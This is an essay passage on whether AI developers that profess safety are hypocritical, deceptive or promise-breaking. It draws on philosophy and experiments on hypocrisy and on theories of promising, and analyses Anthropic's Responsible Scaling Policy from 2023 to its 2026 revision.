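Whether the researcher was deceived depends on what she believed. Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index, so someone who joined because it seemed the most careful developer was arguably right, but its grade was only a C+, which counts against the belief that it was safe in absolute terms. "Safety comes first" could encourage either belief. A developer can therefore benefit when people believe it is safe, while being prepared to defend only the claim that it is more careful than its competitors.

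A true belief can also become false later. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of its commitments to pause was right about the policy, which lasted until February 2026. The company deceived her only if it already didn't intend to keep to the policy when she joined, or if it let her go on believing the policy was in force after dropping it. She might still complain that the company broke a promise, which is a separate wrong that doesn't require deception.

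The premise about fault is the hardest to defend, because people often cause false beliefs innocently. A developer might sincerely announce that it will delay any launch that fails its safety tests, then launch a model that fails them. How much blame it deserves for the announcement depends on what grounds it had for believing it. If it had never delayed a launch, and its funding depended on launching on time, it was careless to speak so confidently about what it would do under pressure. If it had already delayed two launches at great expense, it had good reason to expect that it would do so again. The announcement was then an honest mistake about its own future conduct, for which it deserves little or no blame.

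That excuse covers only the period before the launch. Afterwards the developer knows that the announcement misleads people, and if it leaves the announcement up and keeps using it to attract employees and customers, it is deceiving them. So for a sincere developer, the extra blame for professing safety can start near zero and grow until it corrects the announcement.

Some evidence suggests that sincere hypocrites are common. *Neural and Cognitive Signatures of Guilt Predict Hypocritical Blame* reports a study in which 62 UK adults lay in a brain scanner and decided whether to make money by inflicting pain on others. They then judged how blameworthy other people were for identical decisions. Signs of guilt predicted hypocritical blame, which suggests that at least some people who blame others for what they do themselves really accept the standard they voice. If they misrepresent anything,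 it is how far they live by that standard.

The last premise, that the indifferent developer has deceived nobody, holds only if silence isn't misleading. A hospital that buys a model may assume that somebody tested it. A developer that knows it ran no tests, and knows that the hospital assumes it did, is also profiting from a false belief. It is probably less guilty than a developer that wrote "We test every model", because it didn't create the belief, but the difference is one of degree. The argument is strongest when the indifferent developer is open about its indifference, because a company that tells every customer it doesn't test for dangerous uses hasn't tricked them.

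### Blame as a signal

The deception argument is hard to apply to developers that believed what they said and to developers whose professions of safety fooled nobody. The philosopher Adam Piovarchy gives an account of hypocrisy that covers both in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*. He begins with the problem that blame helps people solve.

Suppose four people have £10 each and can put it into a pot. The organiser doubles whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with £20. If one person holds back, he ends up with £25 and the others with £15. If only one person contributes, she ends up with £5. Piovarchy thinks that much of morality has this structure, and that most people will contribute if they expect enough others to do so. They therefore need some assurance that others will contribute, and some way to penalise those who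 hold back.

Blame helps with both. Following the philosophers David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas, Piovarchy treats blame as a signal that the blamer is committed to a norm and willing to enforce it. The signal is credible because blaming someone is unpleasant, can provoke retaliation, and may mean giving up the benefits of working with them. Someone who didn't care about theft would be unlikely to bother blaming a thief. Hypocritical blamers send the signal without being sufficiently committed to the norm. If enough of them go unchallenged, people can no longer tell whom to rely on and eventually ignore the signal. Everyone therefore has an interest in objecting to hypocrites.

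Blame is only one way to signal commitment. Piovarchy applies the same reasoning to statements that criticise nobody, so a developer that talks only about its own caution can also send a dishonest signal. He also thinks people can partly cancel the signal by admitting they have the same fault, since they are then no longer inviting others to count on them.

On this view, a signal is dishonest if the sender lacks the commitment it signals, even if the sender is sincere or the audience knows better. A developer that wrongly believed itself committed to safety has sent a dishonest signal, and so has one whose claims nobody believed. Piovarchy compares this to basketball, where the referee penalises a foul even if the player gained nothing from it. People may object to each hypocritical act, even one that does no damage, because acts of that type would ruin the system if they were common.

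This gives outsiders reason to object to the sincere developer and challenge its claims, but it is a poor reason to think the developer more culpable. Nobody blames a harmless fly for the false signal sent by its wasp-like stripes. Piovarchy himself says that whether a wrongdoer deserves blame depends on facts about the wrongdoer at the time of acting. For the sincere developer, the relevant facts are whether it had good grounds for its confidence and what it did once it knew better.

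One of his examples also helps show where the extra blame belongs. Two pastors condemn gay sex, and one of them turns out to have gay sex himself. Many people who see nothing wrong with gay sex object to both pastors, but more to the hypocrite. They don't think his sexual conduct was bad, so they can't think hypocrisy made it worse, and their extra objection must be to his preaching, given how he lives. By analogy, the extra fault of a developer that professed safety would lie in what it told people, and the release itself would be no worse than another developer's.

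Commitment also comes in degrees. Piovarchy considers a vegetarian who eats meat once, and finds it unclear whether she would be a hypocrite to blame regular meat-eaters, since her long record of abstaining is evidence that she means it. A developer that has skipped one safeguard in ten releases is in a similar position. So if the sacrifices that Dario Amodei lists for Anthropic were real, a lapse or two would not show that the company's professed commitment to safety was false.

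### A game about hiring a vegan

Jeffers and Schaefer (2025) model the same idea mathematically in *The function of hypocrisy norms*. In their game, a vegan organisation wants to give a comfortable job to a real vegan, but a meat-eater might pretend to be one. Three players move in turn: Nature (game theorists' name for chance), the applicant and the interviewer.

- Nature makes the applicant a vegan or a meat-eater. The applicant knows which. The interviewer knows only the proportion of vegans among applicants, here called *q*.
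- The applicant claims to be a vegan or says that eating meat is fine.
- The interviewer revises his estimate of the applicant and decides whether to hire.

Both kinds of applicant get a payoff of 1 if hired and 0 if not. The interviewer gets 1 for hiring a vegan, 0 for hiring a meat-eater, and an amount *a*, between 0 and 1, for hiring nobody. He therefore hires whenever he thinks the chance that the applicant is a vegan is greater than *a*.

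If applicants can lie without penalty, meat-eaters have an incentive to claim to be vegans. The claim then carries no information, so the interviewer can rely only on *q*. Suppose that *a* is 0.5. If 70 per cent of applicants are vegans, he hires everyone and averages 0.7. If 30 per cent are, he hires no one and gets 0.5. If he could tell the two kinds apart, he would average 0.85 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, so the possibility of lying lowers his average in both. It also hurts vegans when they are scarce, because the interviewer doesn't believe them.

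Now suppose that people condemn hypocrites, so that anyone who misstates his diet faces an expected penalty, *k*. A meat-eater who lies his way into the job ends up with 1 − *k*, and one who tells the truth gets nothing. If *k* is less than 1, meat-eaters can still gain by lying, and at least some will lie whenever the interviewer is willing to hire. If *k* is greater than 1, only vegans claim to be vegans, and the interviewer can believe them. Since *k* is an expected penalty, the punishment for those who are caught has to be harsher when detection is rarer. If one liar in five is caught, the punishment has to be more than five times as large as the benefit of getting the job.

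If developers take the applicants' place and a researcher choosing an employer takes the interviewer's, the model gives a reason to judge a developer that falsely professes safety more harshly than one that never claimed it. The model also explains why people hold an employer's condemnation of racism against him when he then discriminates in hiring, even though good words ordinarily count a little in a person's favour despite bad actions. Jeffers and Schaefer point out that if the words could offset the conduct, lying would carry little penalty.

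The model leaves out the developer that matters most here, one that intends to be careful but still gives way. The model's honest applicants run practically no risk of the penalty, because they never intend to do what they condemn. If a sincere developer has a chance *f* of giving way, its expected penalty for professing safety is *fk*. With *k* at 2, a sincere developer that is more likely than not to give way would do better to keep quiet. That might be a good result, since such a developer probably shouldn't be asking for trust. But the penalty is the same for a liar and for a sincere developer that had bad luck, and they don't seem equally guilty.

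A penalty can be worth having because it deters people, even if some of the people penalized don't deserve it. Jeffers and Schaefer say their theory is about the function of the norm against hypocrisy, not the psychology of the people who enforce it. They also concede that people misuse the norm to discredit opponents. The right-wing commentators who attacked Al Gore for his large house and his flights had no objection to large houses or flights. Something similar may be true of Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to be developed faster but signed the statement against Anthropic. Such accusations may deter false claims whatever the accuser's motives.

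### Hypocrites, liars and people who own up

Experiments can at least show whether people react to hypocrites as the signalling theory predicts. The third study by Jordan and colleagues comes closest to the matched comparison. Its 451 participants read about people committing minor offences. In one story, Becky and a friend discuss an acquaintance who downloads music illegally. Becky either says that this is morally wrong, says that she doesn't do it herself, or gives no reply. Then she downloads music illegally. The other stories were about dodging jury duty, ignoring a mother's phone calls and wasting paper.

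Participants rated the characters who had made no reply 44.8 on average, the liars 36.2 and the hypocrites 32.1, with higher numbers meaning a better opinion. The gap between the liars and those who had made no reply was 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The gap between the hypocrites and the liars was smaller, at 0.26.

The smaller gap, between hypocrites and liars, is uncertain. A replication with 338 participants again found that people thought much worse of liars than of silent offenders (36.1 against 46.7), but the difference between hypocrites (34.6) and liars was not statistically significant. The replication was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so it doesn't refute the original finding. In both studies, people rated an offender who had condemned the offence about 12 points worse than one who had said nothing.

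The ratings covered how trustworthy, likeable, honest and good the character was. Becky has just misled her friend, so participants could have rated her lower for dishonesty while thinking her downloading exactly as bad as anyone else's. The ratings therefore don't show that people think hypocrisy makes the offence worse.

Another possible explanation is that by condemning illegal downloads, Becky shows that she knows they are wrong, whereas the silent character may see no harm in them. The fourth study helps to rule this out by introducing "honest hypocrites", who condemn an offence but admit that they sometimes commit it. They know that it is wrong just as well as ordinary hypocrites do, but participants judged them no worse than people who committed the offence and said nothing about it. Jillian Jordan, the lead author, concluded that the false signal accounts for all of people's dislike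 of hypocrites.

The fifth study tested whether the admission simply earned the honest hypocrites enough credit to make up for the hypocrisy. Its characters condemned one offence, committed it, and confessed to a different, equally serious one. Participants did not forgive them. This is evidence that a confession helps only when it corrects the false impression, although the test is imperfect because confessing to a second offence also gives people another reason to dislike the character.

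Disclosing the shortfall would therefore reduce the damage to a developer's reputation. The deception argument implies that disclosure would also make the developer less culpable, because a developer that admits the filter is missing has deceived nobody, even if it is badly at fault for the release.

O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, think that people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys a moral benefit he doesn't deserve, such as a good reputation or a clear conscience. If they are right, Jordan's conclusion that the false signal explains everything is too strong. To separate the two theories, they looked for people who behave better in private than in public and so send no false signal of virtue. Their seven experiments had 3,468 participants in all.

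The first experiment, with 310 participants in the analysis, was about Noel Biderman, who founded Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Participants who learned that he was faithful to his own wife rated him more hypocritical than those who did not (5.23 against 4.62 out of 7, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations). Yet they also had a better opinion of him overall (3.10 against 2.52). So people can find someone more hypocritical and still think better of him. Similarly, a critic can call Anthropic more hypocritical than xAI and think xAI is worse, without contradiction.

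In the second experiment, 156 students read about an accountant whose firm helped either tobacco companies or casinos, and who secretly gave time and money to help addicts. They rated him as more hypocritical when he helped people with the addiction linked to his own firm's work than when he helped people with the other addiction (3.64 versus 3.08). They also gave him slightly less praise in the first case, though the good deeds were the same. A later experiment used 20 different stories and stressed that nobody else knew about the good deeds. Across the project, participants suspected such people of doing good to ease their consciences, and thought them hypocritical when the good deeds did make them feel less guilty.

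This suggests a complaint about AI developers that doesn't depend on their deceiving the public. A large safety team may let everyone else at the company feel better about building a dangerous technology than they should. If so, the employees would be enjoying an undeserved benefit even if the company never published anything about safety. It is less clear that this comfort makes the company more culpable. The comfort matters mostly if it leads people to take risks they would otherwise have refused.

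### Experiments on companies

All of these participants were judging individuals. Research on companies usually measures how hypocritical a company seems when its behaviour conflicts with its claims about social responsibility. In their first study, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that a company seemed more hypocritical if it stated its standards and then broke them than if the bad behaviour came first. Chen, Hang and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*, put the effect of inconsistency when the statement came first at 0.67 standard deviations. The effect of order makes sense, because a company that makes a statement after bad behaviour may have reformed. This effect counts against developers that publish a safety framework before they know whether they can keep to it.

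Wagner, Lutz and Weitz also found that the company could soften the reaction by changing how abstract its policy statement was, and by sending an "inoculation" message, which exposes people to a weak form of a criticism before they hear the full version. If the message honestly warns that the company may fall short, people are right to be more lenient, because the company has given them a truer picture. But a company could also send the message as a precaution without changing its behavior.

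A good record might protect a company or raise the standard that people hold it to. Chen and colleagues tested this with an invented retailer. In one experiment, 190 members of the British public read that the retailer had a strong record of helping unemployed young people in rural areas, read that it had a weak record, or read nothing about its record. All then learned that one of its new shops had damaged a wetland and that bird numbers there had fallen by 55 per cent. On a seven-point scale of hypocrisy, the retailer scored 3.76 with a strong record, 4.50 with a weak one and 4.13 with no known record. A strong record seemed to help by persuading people that the company's motives were genuine.

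The comparison between a weak record and none is closer to the question about professing developers, because it sets a company that made some show of caring against one that made none. The results are inconclusive. In the next experiment, with 325 participants, the order reversed, with scores of 4.42 for the weak record and 4.50 for none. The scale also probably measures some general disapproval. It includes items such as whether the company keeps its promises, yet participants who had read about no promises still gave the company a middling score.

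That larger experiment also varied whether the good record and the lapse concerned the same issue, and a strong record gave less protection when they did. This counts against a developer known for safety that releases a dangerous model, because its lapse is in the area where it earned its reputation. Research published in 2024 similarly found that companies with higher credibility are more likely to suffer when people receive conflicting information about their social responsibility. These findings are compatible with past good deeds having a protective effect, if a company's record earns it some goodwill but people feel more let down when it fails at the thing they trusted it for.

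Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, also distinguish perceptions of hypocrisy that begin with a company's deceptive practices from those that begin with mere inconsistency. Only the first kind lends any support to the deception argument, and a high hypocrisy score could reflect either kind.

### From how people blame to who deserves it

Even a perfect experiment would show only how people blame, and people can blame unfairly. Dong and colleagues (2021) report that a hypocrite's perceived competence affects how much outrage they provoke, even when that competence is unrelated to the hypocritical act. They call this the Calculating Hypocrites Effect. Few people would argue that a developer deserves more blame for misleading the public because its engineers are brilliant, though it might be reasonable to suspect a competent person of having planned the deception.

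The leniency towards people who own up is easier to defend. Someone who discloses a fault no longer deceives anyone about it, which is a reason for leniency independent of the experiments. So the experiments are useful to a moral argument mainly as a source of suggestions. They show which features of a case people respond to, and we then have to ask whether those features should matter. If there is a good reason for a pattern of blame, that reason supports the verdict whatever the survey found.

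None of these experiments made the matched comparison. The offences were mostly minor, and participants rated a character, a company's image or its degree of hypocrisy. A better test would describe the two developers with the missing filter and make clear that they cared equally about safety. Participants would then rate how much each developer was to blame for the deaths and, separately, for misleading people. If they blamed the professing developer more only for misleading people, they would be treating the deception as a separate wrong, as the argument does. If they also blamed it more for the deaths, which its professions had done nothing to cause, their anger at the deception might have influenced that rating.

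## Whether a published safety policy is a promise, and what breaking it adds

A developer can break a promise without deceiving anyone. Suppose it sincerely commits to never releasing a model without the pathogen filter, announces in February that it is dropping this commitment, and releases an unfiltered model in June. Anyone who followed the news had been warned. But a researcher who had turned down a better job because of the commitment might reply that the company owed her the filter, not just a warning. Whether she is right depends on whether publishing the policy amounted to a promise to her, which in turn depends on what makes promises binding.

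### Why promises bind

Promising is strange because people seem to create a duty just by saying they have one. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that no mere act of will could create a duty, and that promising is a useful human invention. He imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on consecutive days. Both would gain by harvesting both fields together, but whoever helps first can't be sure the other will return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their crops. Saying "I promise" solves the problem if people stop trusting anyone who says it and then breaks the promise.

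On this account, it is less clear why someone should keep a promise he could break undetected. John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fairness requires it, because a person who makes a promise takes advantage of a valuable practice that depends on other people's restraint, and so has to do his share. Rawls had argued earlier, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), that the practice would be pointless if people could excuse themselves whenever breaking a promise seemed best on the whole. People make promises to settle beforehand what they will do, which means giving up the freedom to decide again on the merits.

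T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), objects that these theories pick out the wrong victim. If you promise to drive me to hospital and don't turn up, you wrong me, not everyone who benefits from the practice of promising. He also doubts that the wrong depends on a practice. He imagines two strangers with no shared customs on opposite banks of a river, each standing beside a weapon that the other has lost. If one gets his weapon back by leading the other to expect an exchange, then walks off without returning the other's, he has done wrong even if neither has ever heard of promising.

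Scanlon's own explanation is that people have good reason to want assurance about what others will do. His principle of fidelity applies, in slightly simplified form, when

- A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something unless B agrees otherwise,
- A knows that B wants to be assured of this,
- A acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has succeeded, and
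- both of them know all this about each other.

A must then do it unless B consents to the change or A has some special justification.

In *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace pointed out a circularity. B feels assured because she thinks A has a duty to perform, but that duty was supposed to come from the assurance. They suggested combining the theories, so that the social practice gives B a reason for confidence, and A wrongs B in particular by inviting that confidence and then disappointing it.

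Two weaker principles of Scanlon's apply even when nobody has promised anything. The principle of due care requires people to take care not to create reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, if they have good reason to believe that others would suffer significant loss by relying on those expectations. The principle of loss prevention requires anyone who has deliberately or negligently created such an expectation to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Suppose I mention to a neighbour that I'll be at home in August, and I know she is counting on me to feed her dog. If my plans change in June, I can go away as long as I tell her in time to find someone else. If I had promised to feed the dog, a warning would not be enough, and I would have to ask her to release me.

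A third group of philosophers think that a promise gives the promisee authority over part of the promisor's conduct. Joseph Raz holds that to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. David Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), argues that people value this authority for its own sake, apart from any interest in predicting what others will do. Seana Shiffrin, in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (2008), describes the promisor as transferring to the promisee the right to do otherwise. She thinks that people could not have close relationships as equals without the power to do this. That justification fits friends and spouses more easily than it fits a company and the readers of its policy.

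The difference between assurance and authority shows up when the promisee expects the promise to be broken. An unreliable man promises to repay his sister in June, and she doesn't believe him. He has given her no assurance, but she still has the authority to demand the money in June, and only she can release him from the promise.

### What a company would have to do to make one

A published safety policy may lack some features of a promise to a friend, such as a promisee. If promises transfer authority, someone has to be able to insist on performance or waive it, and the public can do neither. The practice theory more easily allows for promises to the public, since politicians make campaign promises to voters in general and everyone understands them as promises. On Scanlon's view, it is enough that some readers want the assurance and that the company knows this and sets out to provide it.

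Acceptance is another condition of a promise. People can normally turn down a promise, but nobody asks the public whether it wants a safety policy. A recruit who mentions the policy when she takes the job has done something close to accepting it. The company must also intend to be bound, or at least appear to. A company that writes "we plan to test every model" is reporting what it expects to do, whereas one that writes "we commit to testing every model" is normally inviting people to hold it to that.

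The developer's right to revise its policy is the hardest feature to assess. Thomas Hobbes observed that someone who can release himself whenever he likes is not bound. If a developer can drop its policy at any time, for any reason, it has promised nothing about safeguards. But a right to revise can be narrower than that. Suppose a friend agrees to look after your dog in August, but says she may adjust the arrangements as she gets to know the dog and might have to pull out if she falls ill. She can move the morning walk without breaking her promise. But if she is healthy and tells you in July that she won't look after the dog, she has broken it, even though you knew that the arrangements could change.

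### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) presented it as a "public commitment" to a framework that would evolve. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic classed its then-current models as ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Each higher level required stronger protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it would pause training or delay release if it became able to build models before it had the protections they required, and it undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

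Under the policy, the board would have to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, and Anthropic would publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level. It described only one case for loosening the policy substantially, an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It also considered and rejected the excuse that rivals are dangerous too. In a 2023 footnote on how to measure risk, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

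Anthropic repeated the commitment to at least one identifiable audience. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company said it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps their most notable aspect.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a wider exit. In a footnote, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's published list of that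 version's notable changes does not mention the wider exit.

Anthropic then made smaller changes. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

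### What employees told outsiders

Many people learned about the policy by talking to Anthropic's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, meaning that it would constrain Anthropic even if the company later wanted to abandon it. He says they contrasted it with vaguer assurances the company might have given, and said he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds.

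*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one such public exchange. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment and accused the critic of not having read the document. When Anthropic later dropped the commitment, Hubinger said that he had defended only the clarity of the text and had never claimed that it would stay the same. That is true of his literal words, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do, and most readers would have taken his reply as an answer to that.

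Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks Habryka's example is poor but accepts the broader criticism. In remarks Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the early text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault.

### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now in the second category, and the company says it cannot commit to following them alone. To make up for this, it introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report every three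 to six months on the risks of its models.

Anthropic kept part of its commitment to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have such a case, it will also delay as needed to match them. These conditions will rarely hold, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they do. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also did not remove any protections already in place.

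Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests of dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards. A RAND Corporation report had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

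The first and third reasons are weaker as excuses than they look. In 2023 Anthropic committed to achieve the safeguards or pause, so if it finds that it can't achieve them, it is in the situation in which it said it would pause. The company could still pause, and had said that it would plan its finances for a pause. It now believes that pausing alone would do no good, but that is an argument about whether keeping the commitment is wise.

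Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, makes that argument most fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so in the text. He thinks a pause by one company would probably make it look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He also thinks the old commitments were harming safety work. Staff had to choose between attempting near-impossible security, with little chance of success, and making slow, piecemeal improvements. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that one had could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted it gone.

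Karnofsky acknowledges that the old policy made it easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that." But he objects to the idea that loosening a commitment is dishonourable in itself. He would like people to ask only whether the new policy is better.

Mowshowitz replies that people relied on the old policy. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the commitments later. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises, and that a commitment conditional on rivals' behaviour should say so plainly. He also thinks the 2024 exit clause does not cover what the company has done. That clause applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold first or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to cross first. He suspects that by the time it released Claude Opus 4.6, shortly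 before the change, the company was already basing its decisions on whether its own arguments seemed reasonable.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, thought the company or its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies at a time when governments were more willing to regulate. He also thought it plausible, though he could not confirm it, that the commitments had helped to attract investors. Thomas replied that they had probably been used to dismiss critics and that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the claim about arguing for voluntary policies, saying the company had hoped that voluntary commitments would become a model for regulation, and he declined to discuss fundraising.

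The quarrel revived an older one. Several people say Anthropic's employees once told them the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning it would not build the most powerful models. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, says he was told this in 2022 as a reason to worry less. By early 2026 Anthropic's models were at the frontier. Mowshowitz accepts that the company may never have strictly promised this, but says it must have known that people believed it and were making major life decisions because of it. The claim is hard to assess because most of the evidence is in private conversations. Thomas thinks such talk mattered more to recruitment than the scaling policy did.

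### Whether it was a promise

If promising is a social practice, whether Anthropic made a promise depends on which practice it was taking part in. Companies publish many policies that nobody treats as promises. A shop, for example, can shorten its refund period for future customers without wronging anyone. But Anthropic repeatedly called its policy a commitment, and its employees cited it to people who doubted that the company would stop. Rawls would add that Anthropic accepted the benefits of promising, such as the trust of critics and recruits. On this theory, when Karnofsky wishes that people would judge each revision on its merits, he is wishing that the policy had not been a promise. He may be right that a different kind of policy would have been better, but Anthropic needed to make clear at the beginning that its policy was not a promise, before it benefited from people taking it as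 one.

The practice theory still allows exceptions that everyone understood when the promise was made. Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions applied. No rogue state was on the verge of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic wrote in the new version that the other situation, in which rivals move ahead while one developer pauses, "has not yet arisen". It therefore relied on its general right to update the policy. That right plainly covered redefining a test or adding a level, but much less plausibly covered removing the pause, which Hubinger had described as the substance of the policy.

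Scanlon's theory gives different answers for different people. A researcher meets all of Scanlon's conditions if she wanted to know whether the company would stop, heard from its staff that it would, believed them and took the job, provided that the staff had authority to speak for the company. Habryka probably doesn't meet them, because he didn't believe the assurances, though he may have received more explicit ones than anyone. He had told people for years that nobody could achieve the security Anthropic was aiming for, and that they should expect Anthropic to change the standard before it applied. Most of the public had never heard of the policy, so Anthropic owed them nothing under the principle of fidelity.

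Anthropic has its best defence if a promise transfers authority to the person it is made to. Anthropic never gave outsiders the power to insist on a pause or to excuse it from one. The board kept the power to change the policy, and outsiders could expect only that the company would follow its procedure and publish the result. The board approved the change, and Anthropic published it on the day it took effect. The employees who urged Habryka to hold the company to its thresholds came closer to giving him a claim, and on this view his disbelief would not matter. But an employee can't give away the company's right to decide what it trains.

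The combined theory that Kolodny and Wallace suggest seems to fit the case best. Anthropic used the language of an established practice to gain the confidence of particular people, and it knew they wanted the assurance. So the policy was plausibly a promise to those people, though not to everyone, to pause if the company lacked the safeguards, unless something like its stated exceptions arose. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise without asking them. Someone who gives more weight to the revision clause, or who thinks only a transfer of authority can make a promise, could reasonably disagree.

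Even if the policy was not a promise, much of the complaint survives under Scanlon's weaker principles. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas recalls that staff could follow early discussion of something like it a month earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic published a version that still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. That wasn't a lie, because the board had not decided anything and, by Mowshowitz's account, approved the change only very shortly before the announcement. But the company knew that outsiders were basing decisions on the policy, and due care required a sentence telling them that the policy was under serious reconsideration.

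The ambition of the commitments raises a similar problem. Karnofsky recalls that when he was first promoting such policies, before he joined Anthropic, he already thought that protecting models from state hackers would be unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He thought it was worth agreeing on the goal anyway and "figure something out" later. That is a sensible enough way to set goals, but a poor basis for an assurance, because the people receiving it don't know that part of the plan is to work out later what happens if the goal isn't met.

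The weaker principles also apply to the belief that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier. If the company knew that people were taking jobs because of that belief, and that it might build the most capable models, it should have corrected them, whether or not anyone had promised anything. If only a few employees privately said it would stay behind, and the executives never heard of it, the company is much less at fault.

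### Open revision, silent breach and what remains owed

Suppose a friend who promised to take your dog in August decides in July that she won't. She can tell you, which leaves you a few weeks to find a kennel, or she can say nothing and leave the dog alone in August. Both break the promise, but saying nothing also deceives you and removes your chance to limit the damage. Anthropic acted like the friend who tells you. In February it broke its word about what it would do in the future, and it said so before a model that the old rules would have stopped could harm anyone. By its own account, it had not yet trained or released a model in the circumstances that would have required a pause.

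On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) also reports some actual lapses. It says that in the first year it completed one set of tests three days late, left some standard techniques out of others, and did not design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Unlike the change of February 2026, they breached the policy, yet hardly anyone minds them, because so little depended on them and the company admitted them.

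Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the 2024 clause, which would tempt it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third option, though they at first reacted badly to the change. Mowshowitz largely agrees that it was honest. Habryka goes further and thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it.

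But a justified breach can still leave something owed. If your friend pulls out because her mother is in hospital, nobody would blame her, but she would still owe you an apology, an early phone call, and perhaps an offer to share the cost of the kennel. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, philosophers sometimes say that one can infringe a person's right without violating it. The right still exists even when there is a good enough reason to override it. Habryka and Mowshowitz take this view of Anthropic. Both consider its decision correct or at least defensible, and both think that people should still hold it to account.

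Karnofsky worries that a strong presumption against loosening a policy makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. That is a reason to be careful about penalties, but not a reason to avoid explaining the change or helping the people it left worse off. A company can do both and still abandon a bad policy immediately.

The staff who joined or stayed because of the pause have the strongest claim. They were entitled to early notice, and those already inside the company seem to have had it, since drafts circulated for months. Recruits deciding in late 2025 may not have. Anthropic can't give people back several years of their careers, but it can make it easy to leave. It has at least committed not to use agreements that stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It could reasonably go further and let people who joined because of the pause keep pay they would otherwise lose by resigning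 early.

Anthropic owes the critics its staff brushed aside an admission that their doubts were reasonable. Karnofsky and Thomas have each partly made that admission, but both were speaking for themselves. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said of the change that he didn't think Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn", which is little help to a critic whom its employees had accused of not reading the policy. Investors may also have claims, but whether a court would enforce them depends on the law of misleading statements.

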